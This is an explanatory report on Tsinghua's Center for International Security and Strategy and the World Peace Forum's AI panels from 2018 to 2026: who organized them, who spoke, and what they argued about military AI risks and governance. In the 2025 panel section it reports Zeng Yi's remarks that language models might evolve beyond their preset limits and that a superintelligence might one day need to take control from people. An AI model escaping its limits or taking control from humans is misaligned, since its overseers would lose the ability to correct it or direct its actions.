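# Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the AI sessions of the World Peace Forum

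## The World Peace Forum and the Tsinghua center

The World Peace Forum is a conference on international security that Tsinghua University holds in Beijing most summers with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a diplomatic body founded in 1949. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua. It studies world order and China's relations with other powers, and artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. The forum also holds sessions on AI, and the center has organized, co-hosted or supplied speakers for several of them. Published accounts differ on how much of the forum itself the center has run.

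### The forum

The forum first met on July 7 and 8, 2012. Xi Jinping, then China's vice president, opened it and told the guests that no country could achieve "absolute security" on its own, as Tsinghua University reported in *World Peace Forum Held* (2012). The forum has met every year since except 2020, when the pandemic delayed the ninth forum until 2021 and Tsinghua held a video conference instead.

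Each forum now lasts three days. The July 2026 program had four plenary sessions, a lunch dialogue and 21 panels, according to Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua, highlighting global governance*. The plenaries are for the whole audience and cover broad themes. At one in 2026, former foreign ministers of Pakistan, Jordan and Australia discussed how to rebuild peace in the Middle East. The panels run in parallel and cover narrower subjects. The AI sessions are panels, and they make up a small part of the program. The 2025 program, translated in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong's press briefing ahead of 13th World Peace Forum* (2025), had 18 panels, two of them with AI in the title.

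An organization can co-host a panel at the World Peace Forum without being an organizer of the forum itself. In 2018 the Asia Foundation, an American development organization, ran a panel on Korea jointly with Tsinghua. It was the foundation's third panel at the forum, after one on Afghanistan in 2015 and one on the US election in 2016. The Asia Foundation's *Asia Foundation Co-Hosts Panel on the Korean Peninsula at World Peace Forum* (2018) names Tsinghua and CPIFA as the organizers of the forum as a whole.

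Attendance figures for the forum vary by source. Tsinghua University's press release *14th World Peace Forum Calls for International Security Cooperation in Global Peace* (2026) reports over 400 participants, plus more than 200 journalists, for 2026. For 2025, the university's *13th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua* reports nearly 400, while Xinhua's *13th World Peace Forum held in Beijing with focus on global security* (2025) reports more than 1,200 guests from 86 countries. The university probably counted people at the opening ceremony, while Xinhua, the state news agency, counted everyone who came over the three days, but this is a guess. The forum has not grown steadily. The Asia Foundation counted only about 270 participants in 2018, compared with the roughly 500 guests reported for 2014 in Tsinghua University's *3rd World Peace Forum Held at Tsinghua*.

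### The center and the people who lead it

CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) gives the center's founding date as November 7, 2018. The forum had already met seven times by then. Fu Ying, a retired diplomat, came up with the idea for the center. In her founding message on the CISS website, she wrote that a good Chinese think tank on foreign affairs should be "thirst-quenching", meaning that its research should be specific enough for policymakers to use. It should also explain China to foreigners, who in her view get too much biased information, and serve "the Party, the country and the people". She gave the center two missions, advising on foreign policy and presenting China's positions abroad, and named AI as a main research interest alongside global order, security governance and national security.

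CISS still describes itself as serving China's foreign policy and national security, so when its scholars propose rules for military AI to a foreign audience, they are doing both of the jobs that Fu set out. This doesn't make the center's AI research wrong or insincere.

CISS is small. It lists 17 people under leadership and research, including two non-resident fellows and four doctoral researchers, and another eight who run the office and its projects. Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, heads the center's five-member management committee, which also includes the secretary-general of the university's education foundation.

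Much less is on record about funding. CISS (2026) acknowledged support from the Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation for one of the center's own conferences in March 2026. That sponsorship is little evidence of who pays the center's salaries and no evidence of who funds the World Peace Forum.

Fu Ying served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, as vice foreign minister, and as chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she recalls discussing AI with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in Beijing in November 2019, when she asked whether China and the United States would use the technology together or against each other.

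English-language sources variously call Fu Ying the center's director, chair and founding chair. The variation may partly come from translation, since the Chinese word *zhuren* can mean either "director" or "chair". The China Development Research Foundation's *Fu Ying*, a conference biography from March 2019, lists her as director. The directory On Think Tanks lists her as the center's leader for 2021 and Da Wei for 2023. The handover had taken place by early 2022, since CISS called Da Wei its director in a notice of a seminar on January 14 of that year. China-US Focus' *Fu Ying*, an author page with articles from 2025, gives her title as "Founding Chair", as does her essay about Kissinger, which mentions events of September 2025.

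CISS itself, however, called her "Director" again in October 2026, when she led a Chinese delegation to an Arctic conference in Iceland. This looks like a reused old title, not a return to the job. The center's current staff list has Da Wei, a professor in Tsinghua's Department of International Relations, as director, with Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian as deputies. Xiao, who matters most for AI, is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and runs the university's Office of International Affairs.

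### Who runs the forum

Four other bodies turn up in accounts of the forum, and it is easy to take one for another or for the center.

- The Institute of International Relations (TUIIR in some sources) is a separate Tsinghua institute. It began in October 2010 as the Institute of Modern International Relations, with the scholar Yan Xuetong as dean, and took its present name in 2015, according to Tsinghua University's *Introduction to Department of International Relations*. Some reports kept using the old name for years afterwards. Yan is now its honorary president.
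- The Institute for AI International Governance works on AI rules and is also at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, headed it in 2020.
- The forum's secretariat handles the program and the guests. Its head is the forum's secretary-general, for many years Yan Xuetong and now Yang Bin, a senior university official.
- CPIFA is outside the university altogether. It co-hosts the forum as one of many activities.

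The institutions share several people. Yan and Xue both sit on the center's academic committee. Fu became honorary dean of Yan's institute around the time she set up the center, and Xiao Qian works for both the center and the AI institute. A name on a panel is therefore weak evidence about which institution organized it. The center also holds its own annual International Forum on Security and Strategy in Beijing, which drew just over 60 participants in March 2026. Its name is similar to that of the July event, but the two are otherwise unrelated.

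The sources contradict each other on who organizes the forum as a whole. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020), published in June of that year, says that Tsinghua hosts the forum, CPIFA co-organizes it, and it is "organized by CISS". *Yan Xuetong on Blinken's China visit, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, etc* (Zichen, 2023), from a newsletter on Chinese politics, says that Yan's institute organizes the forum every July.

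Chinese event notices often distinguish the nominal host from the body that does the practical work, and the center's wording probably follows that custom. If so, the center was claiming to do the practical work, not to own the forum. But that claim is much more accurate for some years than for others.

- From 2012 to 2018 it cannot be right, since the center did not exist until four months after the 2018 forum.
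- In 2019 it is possible but unconfirmed. Yan was secretary-general and moderated the opening. Fu attended, but Tsinghua University's *The Eighth World Peace Forum Held at Tsinghua* lists her by her post in the legislature, with no mention of the center.
- In 2020 the center's role is clearest. It organized the AI session of the video conference jointly with the Institute for AI International Governance, and it wrote the description at that time.
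- From 2021 to 2023 the evidence favors Yan's institute. He appears as both secretary-general and institute director in Xinhua's *9th World Peace Forum to be held in Beijing* (2021), he was still secretary-general in 2022, and in 2023 the institute supplied the transcript of the forum's press briefing.
- By June 2025 the university had put Yang Bin in charge. At the press briefing that month he spoke for the secretariat and thanked Yan, as his predecessor, and the institute for what they had contributed. He was still secretary-general in July 2026.

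For 2024, the sources name only the two hosts. "Organized by CISS" fairly describes one session in 2020, and perhaps others in 2019 and 2020, but it may not be accurate for the World Peace Forum in general.

### Is the forum non-governmental?

The organizers have called the forum non-governmental from the start, on the grounds that no ministry hosts it. In 2024, Xinhua described it as the first high-level forum on global security held by Chinese non-governmental organizations, meaning Tsinghua and CPIFA. In *Speech by H.E. Yang Jiechi*, Yang (2012), who was foreign minister at the time of the first forum, similarly called it a joint effort by a famous university and an organization for exchanges between peoples. The guest list also gives the label some support, since most of the prominent foreign speakers are former ministers, former heads of government and scholars, who can speak more freely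 than serving officials and cannot commit their governments to anything.

The hosts' own documents make it hard to see the forum as independent of the government. Tsinghua describes the 2019 forum as non-governmental and, in the same sentence, as "held under the approval of the State Council", China's cabinet. Tsinghua is a public university with a party committee, and the committee's secretary and a vice minister of education both attended the 2026 opening.

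CPIFA is even closer to the state. Premier Zhou Enlai proposed it in 1949 and served as its honorary president, and On Think Tanks classes both its business model and its affiliation as government. Its specialty is "people-to-people diplomacy". Wang Chao, then the institute's president, wrote in *People-to-People Diplomacy* (2019) that the Communist Party put the idea forward, that it forms part of China's overall diplomacy, and that it has to safeguard national interests. CPIFA lists the World Peace Forum among the events it uses to present China to foreign countries.

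Senior Chinese officials have usually opened the forum. After Xi in 2012, the speakers included Vice President Li Yuanchao in 2015 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Yuanchao Addresses the Opening Ceremony of the Fourth World Peace Forum*) and Vice Premier Liu Yandong in 2016. In *Address by Vice Premier Liu Yandong* (2016), Liu opened the forum on behalf of the government and called it non-governmental. Vice President Wang Qishan spoke in 2019 and Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the keynote in 2021, according to Tsinghua University's *9th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua*. Vice President Han Zheng has opened every forum from 2023 (CPIFA, *The 11th World Peace Forum Held in Beijing*, 2023) to 2026, when he used part of his speech to promote China's plans for global AI governance. The exception was 2022, when the forum was partly online and the university's president, Wang Xiqin, gave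 the opening remarks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua hosts the 10th World Peace Forum*.

Tang Jiaxuan, a former state councilor (a rank just below vice premier), chaired the forum in its early years. Since at least 2019 the chairman has been the president of Tsinghua, but Tsinghua is a public university, so the change didn't move the forum very far from the state.

So the label describes the form of the event accurately but is misleading about its independence. The forum is not a meeting between governments, and a Chinese professor who speaks on a panel there about military AI is not announcing state policy. But the cabinet approves the forum, a party-led diplomatic body co-hosts it, and a national leader nearly always opens it.

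### Some terms

"Military AI" covers any use of AI by armed forces. Much of it is mundane, like planning supplies or sorting through satellite images. The arguments are mostly about AI involved in the use of force.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. One example is a missile that circles over an area and dives on any radar that matches a stored pattern. A drone that a pilot steers onto a target by video link is not autonomous in this sense, however much software it carries.

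Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand an attack well enough, and keep enough authority over it, to be responsible for the result. Almost everyone at these meetings can endorse the phrase because it doesn't specify how much control is enough. It might require a person to approve each strike, or only to set limits beforehand on the place, time and kind of target, which are very different rules for a weapon designer.

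International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, old or new. The main duties in an attack are to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions.

Strategic stability exists when rival powers, especially nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. It depends on each side's beliefs as well as its weapons. If a government fears an enemy could destroy its missiles before it can launch them, it has a reason to fire early, even if the fear is mistaken.

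A Track II dialogue brings together experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments ("Track I" is official diplomacy). Participants can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise, and pass the useful ones on to officials at home. Nothing they agree on is binding. The center's talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are a Track II dialogue, and CISS counts 14 rounds since October 2019.

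## Who organized the AI sessions and who spoke, 2018 to 2026

The World Peace Forum held or planned at least one AI session in seven of the nine years from 2018 to 2026. The center organized the 2019 session alone and the 2020 session with a partner. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, ran panels in 2025 and 2026 with Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations. The center says it also co-hosted the 2025 panel, but the ICRC's account doesn't mention this.

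| Date | Session | Organizers | Moderator | Known speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | "Artificial Intelligence and Security" and "Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence" | – | – | – |
| July 9, 2019 | "Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Governance" | CISS | Fu Ying | 16 |
| June 16, 2020 | "AI in the Post-Pandemic Era" (online) | CISS and the Institute for AI International Governance | Liang Zheng | 5 |
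| July 2021 | A panel on AI and international security | – | – | – |
| July 3, 2023 | "The GPT Moment and Artificial Intelligence Security" (tentative program) | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Global Regulation" | – | – | 2, probably |
| July 4, 2025 | "Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI in Armed Conflict" | ICRC and the Institute of International Relations; CISS says it co-hosted | Balthasar Staehelin | 5 |
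| July 3, 2026 | "The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflict and Its Implications" | ICRC and the Institute of International Relations | Fiona Barnaby | 5 |
| July 2026 | A closed-door panel on AI and international security | – | Yasmin Afina | 1, for opening remarks |

A dash marks a detail missing from the published accounts.

### 2018 to 2020

The titles of the two AI panels in 2018 come from Tsinghua University's *International security*, which does not list the speakers. Lora Saalman, a researcher on AI and nuclear weapons, probably spoke at the forum. She sat on three Chinese-language AI panels in Beijing from July 15 to 17, and EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018) lists Fu Ying among the chairs. But the institute counted the forum together with an academic conference that Tsinghua organized around the same dates. The forum ended on July 15,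 so some of Saalman's panels probably belonged to the conference, and Fu may not have chaired anything at the forum itself. The center did not exist yet at the time.

In 2019 the center had its own session on the last day of the two-day forum. Guan and Sun (2019), in *World Peace Forum calls for joint effort to common benefits*, counted 22 panels that year. Fu moderated the center's session, where 16 experts spoke in two rounds and took questions from students, journalists and observers. CISS (2019) named 16 people besides Fu and the team that presented a survey, so the full list of speakers is probably known.

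Four of them came from American think tanks that work on defense. Paul Scharre was a director at the Center for a New American Security, and Gregory Allen had been an adjunct fellow there. Tom Stefanick was at Brookings, and Rand Waltzman was deputy chief technology officer of the RAND Corporation. Saalman also returned, this time for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She also took part in that year's academic conference, and in her Chinese-language talks that week she discussed how AI affects nuclear deterrence and arms control, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Talks AI and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*.

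Two more guests worked on ethics and standards. Wendell Wallach was an ethicist at Yale and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. John Havens ran an ethics program for autonomous systems at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body.

The other nine worked in mainland China or Hong Kong. Zhang Bo, who directed Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the keynote, and his deputy Sun Maosong also spoke. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, had just helped draft China's national principles for AI governance. Helen Meng came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Malcolm Forster, a philosopher, from Fudan University. Wu Shenkuo specialized in cyber law at Beijing Normal University, and Luan Qun directed policy research at the China Center for Information Industry Development. The two company speakers were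 Yu Kai, the founder of Horizon Robotics, and Yang Peng, who was responsible for information security at Tencent.

This was a general session on AI. According to the center's summary, only Saalman, Stefanick and Scharre discussed military uses, while others discussed technical standards, Chinese philosophy, hackers and machine translation.

The center also released a report by its AI project team at the session, *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth*. Yu Yang, an associate professor at Tsinghua, led the presentation with two third-year electronic engineering students, Teng Long and Jiang Jianping. They said that young people worried mainly about jobs, consumption and the security of their personal information, while experts paid more attention to politics, the military and security. These findings are hard to weigh because the center's account of the launch doesn't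 include a sample size, percentages or a description of how the team found its respondents. The comparison with experts may be the presenters' impression of the debate, since the report's title mentions only young people.

The 2020 session was much smaller. Liang Zheng, vice president of the Institute for AI International Governance, presided over five speakers by video. Two were from Tsinghua: Xue Lan, who headed the same institute, and Zhang Yaqin, dean of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other three worked in the United States. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who founded a center on making AI compatible with human interests. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Wallach returned for a second year. After the talks, they took questions from the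 online audience and media about selling AI products during the pandemic, relations between China and the United States, and arms control.

CISS co-organized that session but did not list the moderator or any of the five speakers as affiliated with the center. The closest link was Xue's seat on its academic committee.

### 2021 to 2024

There is little evidence for these years. Tsinghua University's preview of the 2021 forum, *9th World Peace Forum* (2021), lists the influence of AI on international security among the themes of 21 group discussions, along with strategic arms reduction and technological "decoupling". The university expected 106 think tank scholars from 12 countries to take part through hybrid meetings, so any foreign AI speakers probably appeared by video. Fu attended the opening, but the university listed her as president of the Institute of International Relations and omitted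 her post at the center. Even if she had spoken on the AI panel, it would be unclear which institution she represented.

The only source for the 2023 panel is the tentative program that Zichen published on June 20, less than two weeks before the forum. The panel, "The GPT Moment and Artificial Intelligence Security", was scheduled for 9:00 to 10:45 on the forum's last morning in a hotel conference room, at the same time as five other panels, including one on China–US relations. The program listed no speakers or hosts for the panels. Earlier panels had used broad labels like "technology and governance", but this title referred to a particular kind of model.

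The available accounts do not cover AI sessions in 2022 or 2024. *World Peace Forum calls for all countries to share responsibility* (Li, 2024) lists the central questions of the 2024 forum, which were about great powers, middle powers and regional peace, but this doesn't rule out an AI panel.

The center may have helped with any of these sessions. There is no evidence that it did.

### The two panels of 2025

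Of the two AI panels in 2025, the one on armed conflict is the best documented session of the whole series. Balthasar Staehelin, who headed the ICRC's East Asia delegation, moderated it on July 4. The panelists were:

- Bruno Angelet, Belgium's ambassador to China
- Zeng Yi, who had also spoken in 2019
- Mauro Vignati, the ICRC's adviser on digital technologies of warfare
- Gregory Gordon, a law professor at Peking University
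- Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director

They first discussed how AI is changing the battlefield and then how it could serve humanitarian purposes. More than 50 people attended. The ICRC also brought a virtual reality exhibit, "Digital Dilemmas", about the digital threats civilians face in conflict zones.

The accounts differ on who hosted the panel. CISS (2025) announced in its headline that it had co-hosted the panel, without naming a partner. ICRC's *China* (2025) lists the ICRC and the Institute of International Relations as co-hosts and mentions CISS only as Xiao's employer.

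Several details favor the ICRC's version. The center itself reported that Sun Xuefeng, then executive vice dean of the Institute of International Relations, gave the welcome speech, which is usually the host's job. The ICRC's title for the panel also matches the official program, as translated by The East is Read. The center's title for the panel and its theme for the whole forum both differ from the program's. The center also called Zeng Yi the director of the Institute for AI International Governance, while the ICRC and Xinhua (2025) both call him founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A loose translation could explain the different titles but probably not the different jobs given for Zeng, so the center seems to have written its account less carefully.

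On the other hand, the ICRC not mentioning the center is only weak evidence that the center did nothing. Organizations often leave partners out when they write up an event. For example, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) described the ICRC's 2026 panel without mentioning the Institute of International Relations, which was certainly a partner. In 2025 the center could have helped to find speakers, or shared the work through its ties to the Institute of International Relations, and counted either as co-hosting. Xiao also met Staehelin before the panel to discuss further collaboration, which fits either version.

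The ICRC and the Institute of International Relations were hosts, and the center supplied a speaker. The center says it was a third host, which may be true, but it is the only source for that claim.

Much less is known about the other panel, "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Global Regulation". Xinhua covered both panels in one article and did not always specify who spoke on which. It quoted Christian Bessiere, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, and Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy. Neither was on the armed conflict panel, so they probably spoke on this one. The panel's host and moderator are unknown.

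### The two panels of 2026

The ICRC and the Institute of International Relations worked together again on July 3, 2026, on a panel about drones and other unmanned systems. ICRC (2026) reported over 100 participants, about twice the 2025 figure. Boris Kelecevic, acting head of the ICRC's regional delegation, opened the panel with Sun, who had since become the institute's dean. Fiona Barnaby, the delegation's head of humanitarian affairs, chaired it.

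There were five speakers. Robin Geiss directs UNIDIR, and Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the ICRC. Benjamin Ang heads a national security research center at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Qi Haixia is deputy dean of the Institute of International Relations. Senior Colonel Fang Yong is a senior research fellow at the Academy of Military Science and the only speaker at any of these sessions whom the organizers listed with a military rank.

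Nobody from the center was on that list. The center's director, Da Wei, did chair the forum's panel on China–US relations, according to the World Peace Forum Secretariat's *Beyond Bilateral Rivalry* (2026).

The forum's other AI panel that year took place behind closed doors. UNIDIR (2026) reported that Yasmin Afina, one of its researchers, moderated and that Geiss gave the opening remarks, but did not name a host or any other participant. The center probably did not host the panel, since UNIDIR credited it with a July 1 seminar at Tsinghua and a lecture by Geiss that week, but not with the panel. The seminar, which UNIDIR listed separately, is easy to confuse with the panel because it covered much the same subject and Afina moderated its closing roundtable (CISS, 2026).

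### How the mix of speakers changed

The surviving speaker lists, which cover four sessions, show a large shift from American institutions towards humanitarian and UN staff. People from American institutions made up six of the 16 speakers in 2019 and three of the five in 2020. None spoke on the 2025 armed conflict panel or the 2026 unmanned systems panel. The ICRC reported experts from the United States in 2025, but presumably meant Gordon, who teaches in China. No humanitarian or UN staff were listed in 2019 or 2020. In 2025 the ICRC supplied the moderator and one panelist, and in 2026 the ICRC and UNIDIR supplied the chair and two of the five speakers.

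AI scientists also became rarer among the speakers. They made up a large part of the 2019 session, and Russell was among them in 2020, but Zeng was the only one on the 2025 armed conflict panel. In 2026 most speakers on unmanned systems were specialists in law, security and disarmament.

The change of host probably explains much of this. In 2019 the center brought in Americans who worked on defense, including one from Brookings, its future dialogue partner. The ICRC brought its lawyers and technical advisers. The subject also narrowed from AI in general to AI in war. The closest counterpart to the 2019 session is the 2025 panel on risks and regulation, whose two likely speakers were a French computer scientist and the head of a Chinese AI institute. That looks more like the old mix, but without the Americans.

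Worse relations between Washington and Beijing may have played a part, but Americans still attended the forum. Thomas Fingar of Stanford University, for example, spoke on Da Wei's panel in 2026. A speaker list also doesn't show whether somebody declined an invitation or never received one.

No US official appears on any of the four lists. Angelet was the only ambassador and Fang the only officer. The lists also include no one from the American laboratories that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The two company speakers in 2019 were both from Chinese firms, and the later lists have no company employees.

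During the week of the 2026 forum, but away from the forum itself, Geiss met officials from the disarmament department of China's foreign ministry, and UNIDIR visited two Beijing AI companies. If any officials or company researchers spoke at one of the forum's AI sessions, it was most likely the closed-door panel.

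## How the sessions described the risks of military AI

Speakers at the forum's AI sessions largely agreed that military AI is dangerous because it speeds up decisions in war, mistakes civilians for targets and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. They disagreed more about the remedy. Two guests in 2025 wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the center's speakers, Fu Ying in 2019 and Xiao Qian in 2025, called for international governance.

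Almost all of the record consists of summaries by the hosts, usually a few sentences per speaker. Summaries that short tend to keep the conclusions and drop the reasons, so a speaker may have argued for a claim that appears in the record without support.

### Xiao Qian's list of risks

Xiao's remarks at the 2025 panel on AI in armed conflict were the fullest account of the risks by anyone from the center. CISS reported four risks, describing each as a short chain of cause and effect and giving no data.

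Xiao said one risk is that AI speeds up military decisions, which leaves people less time to react and makes misjudgment or unintended escalation more likely. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles. With twenty minutes to respond, an officer can check another sensor or call a colleague, but with only two, the officer will probably believe the warning. If the officer retaliates, the other side faces a real attack and has to respond just as fast.

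The argument is weak where it assumes that faster software leaves less time to decide. If AI only made the analysis quicker, the officer would have more time to think. The officer loses that time if the enemy also speeds up, or if commanders use it to act sooner. This is plausible in a crisis, but CISS recorded no evidence that armies behave this way.

Xiao also said that AI has technical limits in unstructured environments, which can lead to system failures and misidentified targets. A battlefield is such an environment, with smoke, rubble, soldiers in disguise and civilians who drive the same trucks as the army. This is probably her least controversial claim, since machine learning systems tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. Benjamin Ang, the Singaporean security researcher on the 2026 panel, made a similar point about unmanned systems. According to the ICRC, he listed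 biased data, cybersecurity weaknesses and trouble with classification.

Xiao's point about responsibility concerned the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they can't follow. In CISS's account, this opacity "complicates" legal review and oversight, while in Xinhua's it makes legal compliance and effective oversight nearly impossible. Better testing and record-keeping might be enough if opacity is only a complication. But if nobody can check whether a weapon complies with the law, it is hard to see how an army could use it responsibly, and Xiao's argument would support a ban on such weapons.

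Finally, Xiao warned that a monopoly on AI technology could worsen security dilemmas and start a new arms race. In a security dilemma, one country's attempts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too. A country without advanced AI might fear that its rivals will soon be able to defeat it, and rush to catch up or build more of the weapons it already has.

Other speakers worried instead that the technology spreads too easily. Zeng Yi criticized the unchecked flow of military technologies such as drone swarms into civilian markets. In 2026 Qi Haixia, of the Institute of International Relations, said that AI weapons differ from nuclear weapons because they are affordable and easy to use. Both worries can be right, since a few countries may control the most advanced systems while cheap armed drones spread widely. But they require different policies, because sharing technology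 more widely would reduce a monopoly but could make the spread of weapons worse.

### Who is responsible for a drone's mistake?

Xiao illustrated the problem of responsibility with a drone that misidentifies its target. She asked whether the programmer, the commander or the machine itself would be responsible, and said the question was still causing debate. The example appears in Xinhua's report, which gives no answer from her, but not in the center's own summary.

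The programmer may have finished the software years earlier and did not choose the place or time of the attack. A programmer who hid a known fault would clearly share the blame. One who tested the drone carefully and warned about its limits has a good defense, especially if the army used it in conditions the tests never covered.

The case against the commander who launched the drone depends largely on what the commander knew. If the commander had good reason to trust the drone and could not have known that it would mistake a bus for a troop carrier, the strike seems to have been an accident. A conviction would then be unlikely, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The case is much stronger if the commander knew that the drone was unreliable in towns and sent it into one anyway.

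A machine cannot compensate victims, and punishing it would be pointless. Bruno Angelet, the Belgian ambassador, said that the person who decides to let a system make decisions is accountable. "There is no stone or computer that will be accountable," he told the panel. Zeng also rejected the idea that machines can be held accountable.

This rules out one of the three candidates but doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the commander and the programmer. The commander can blame the software, while the programmer can blame the order. Both claims are hard to disprove because the software is opaque, and investigators may be unable to find out why the drone chose that target.

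The gap in responsibility is narrower than the example suggests, though, because under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever made the mistake. It is still unclear which individuals should answer for the mistake. An army could reduce that uncertainty without knowing how the drone's AI reaches its decisions, for example by naming one officer as responsible for each launch and recording what that officer knew about the drone.

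### A ban or governance

Gregory Gordon, the law professor, made the panel's most complete argument for a ban, based on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. He said flawed algorithms and confusing battlefields could cause civilian casualties, and delayed data could lead to excessive harm. For instance, a strike that looks acceptable when a street is empty may not be ten minutes later, when people have come out to shop. Gordon wanted binding rules, a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons and strict regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

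A government could object that it needs better tests, not a new treaty, because the law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters. The ICRC reported that Gordon considered existing legal frameworks insufficient, but it did not explain why. Also, if the problem is flawed algorithms and old data, better algorithms and newer data would weaken the case for a permanent ban.

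The second objection does not apply to an argument from principle. Balthasar Staehelin, the ICRC's moderator, had told Xinhua that March that killing in war should always be a human decision. On that view, even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would be wrong. But someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths has little reason to accept that view.

Angelet also called for a binding international agreement banning fully autonomous weapons, and for the United States, China and the European Union to cooperate on technical standards. Accounts of his remarks on European law conflict. CISS reported that he described the EU's approach as banning lethal autonomous weapons and setting tiers of control for semi-autonomous ones. According to the ICRC, he cited the EU's AI Act and said that its human-centered approach must extend to military uses. The ICRC's version fits the law better,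 since the Act exempts military systems and the EU has no general ban on autonomous weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not remove all the risks that the guests raised. Angelet himself said that AI had not directly caused more conflicts so far, but that its use in intelligence and logistics could make it politically easier to go to war. Neither use involves an autonomous weapon. A treaty on drones and missiles might not cover two risks that Mauro Vignati, the ICRC's technology adviser, described. He warned that autonomous software could endanger energy and water systems, and that generative AI could intensify "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to manipulate what people believe.

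Vignati wanted AI to remain a tool under human control and responsibility, but the accounts of his remarks include no call for a ban. He also described the benefits of AI for aid work, such as finding missing people and mapping patterns of violence. Xinhua gave the example of matching people with displaced relatives when their names have slightly different spellings in Arabic. Vignati mentioned privacy and human rights as risks of these uses. An army could, for instance, use a database of missing people to locate someone in it.

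Zeng described two ways people could lose control. An operator who manages a swarm of drones may have too much to follow, and large language models might evolve beyond their preset limits. If one person has to approve targets for fifty drones, they may only glance at each target and formally approve every strike without really judging any of them. CISS did not explain how language models might evolve beyond their limits.

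Zeng ended by warning that irrational human decisions could eventually make it necessary for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to take control. The ICRC found it "refreshing" that AI might one day stop people from using technology irresponsibly in conflict. Zeng's suggestion seems to conflict with his warning about models that escape their controls, and neither host reported how he reconciled the two.

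Xiao proposed collective international solutions and inclusive regulatory mechanisms. CISS did not report her calling for a ban, and she probably did not call for one, since the same article reported Gordon's and Angelet's calls for a ban. This does not show that she opposes a ban. She may consider one premature or unattainable, and she said that geopolitical tensions were delaying any global consensus. A year later, Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, called a global convention unrealistic in the current climate during a lecture at Tsinghua, according to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*.

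Xiao's proposal for "inclusive mechanisms" covers who takes part in making the rules but leaves their content open. A ban, by contrast, would prohibit certain weapons for everyone, however careful they are. An inclusive body could adopt a ban, agree on testing standards or only set up a hotline, so almost any government could support Xiao's proposal, including one that intends to build autonomous weapons.

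Xiao also said the public knew too little about military AI and that a better informed debate could become the basis for policy. The ICRC ended its account of the panel by urging states to develop binding regulations quickly, but it did not attribute that view to Xiao.

The other 2025 panel, on risks and regulation, also focused more on governance. Christian Bessiere, the French computer scientist, grouped the risks of AI as economic, cultural, military or due to "black box" opacity. He favored a strong, independent, nonprofit international body to guide regulation, but warned that too much oversight could stifle innovation. Gong Ke wanted every country to have a say and considered geopolitical tension the greatest risk to cooperation.

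### What speakers said in 2019 and 2020

Fu Ying had made a more general case for governance at the center's 2019 session. She said that every major technology brings risks, that the risks of AI cross borders, and that countries should therefore look for a path to international governance through dialogue. She also said that China was leading in developing norms, and cited two recent sets of Chinese AI principles. Her argument is persuasive for dangers such as arms races, which no country can stop alone. But it leaves open what the rules should be, and CISS recorded no specific proposal from her on weapons.

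Lora Saalman, the nuclear weapons researcher, made the most detailed argument about military AI that year. She said that AI could make relations between rival powers more stable by improving early warning, defense, reconnaissance and simulation. A government that can reliably tell a false alarm from an attack has less reason to launch in panic. But she added that machine learning and autonomy could also improve missiles and non-strategic nuclear weapons (roughly, shorter-range ones for use in a regional war), encourage arms races and widen the gap between strong and weak countries. The center's summary of her argument is short, but according to the EastWest Institute, her talks in Beijing that week drew on research and workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States.

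Saalman's account complicates Xiao's later point about speed, because software that speeds up a decision might also make the warning more accurate. Whether a crisis becomes more dangerous depends on which effect is larger, and none of the summaries contains an estimate.

Tom Stefanick of Brookings doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future, and he thought it would not open a big gap in military strength as long as countries kept cooperating on basic research. That condition has become harder to meet because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. His forecast now looks wrong for drones, though it could still be right about most other systems. In 2026 Geiss called unmanned systems mainstream in war, and Senior Colonel Fang Yong said they were becoming core military capabilities.

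Paul Scharre, who studied defense at an American think tank, argued that people should keep control of AI in military decisions because the human brain is the most advanced cognitive system. If machines become better than people at a military task, this argument no longer supports human control of that task, but a moral objection to machines deciding to kill would still apply.

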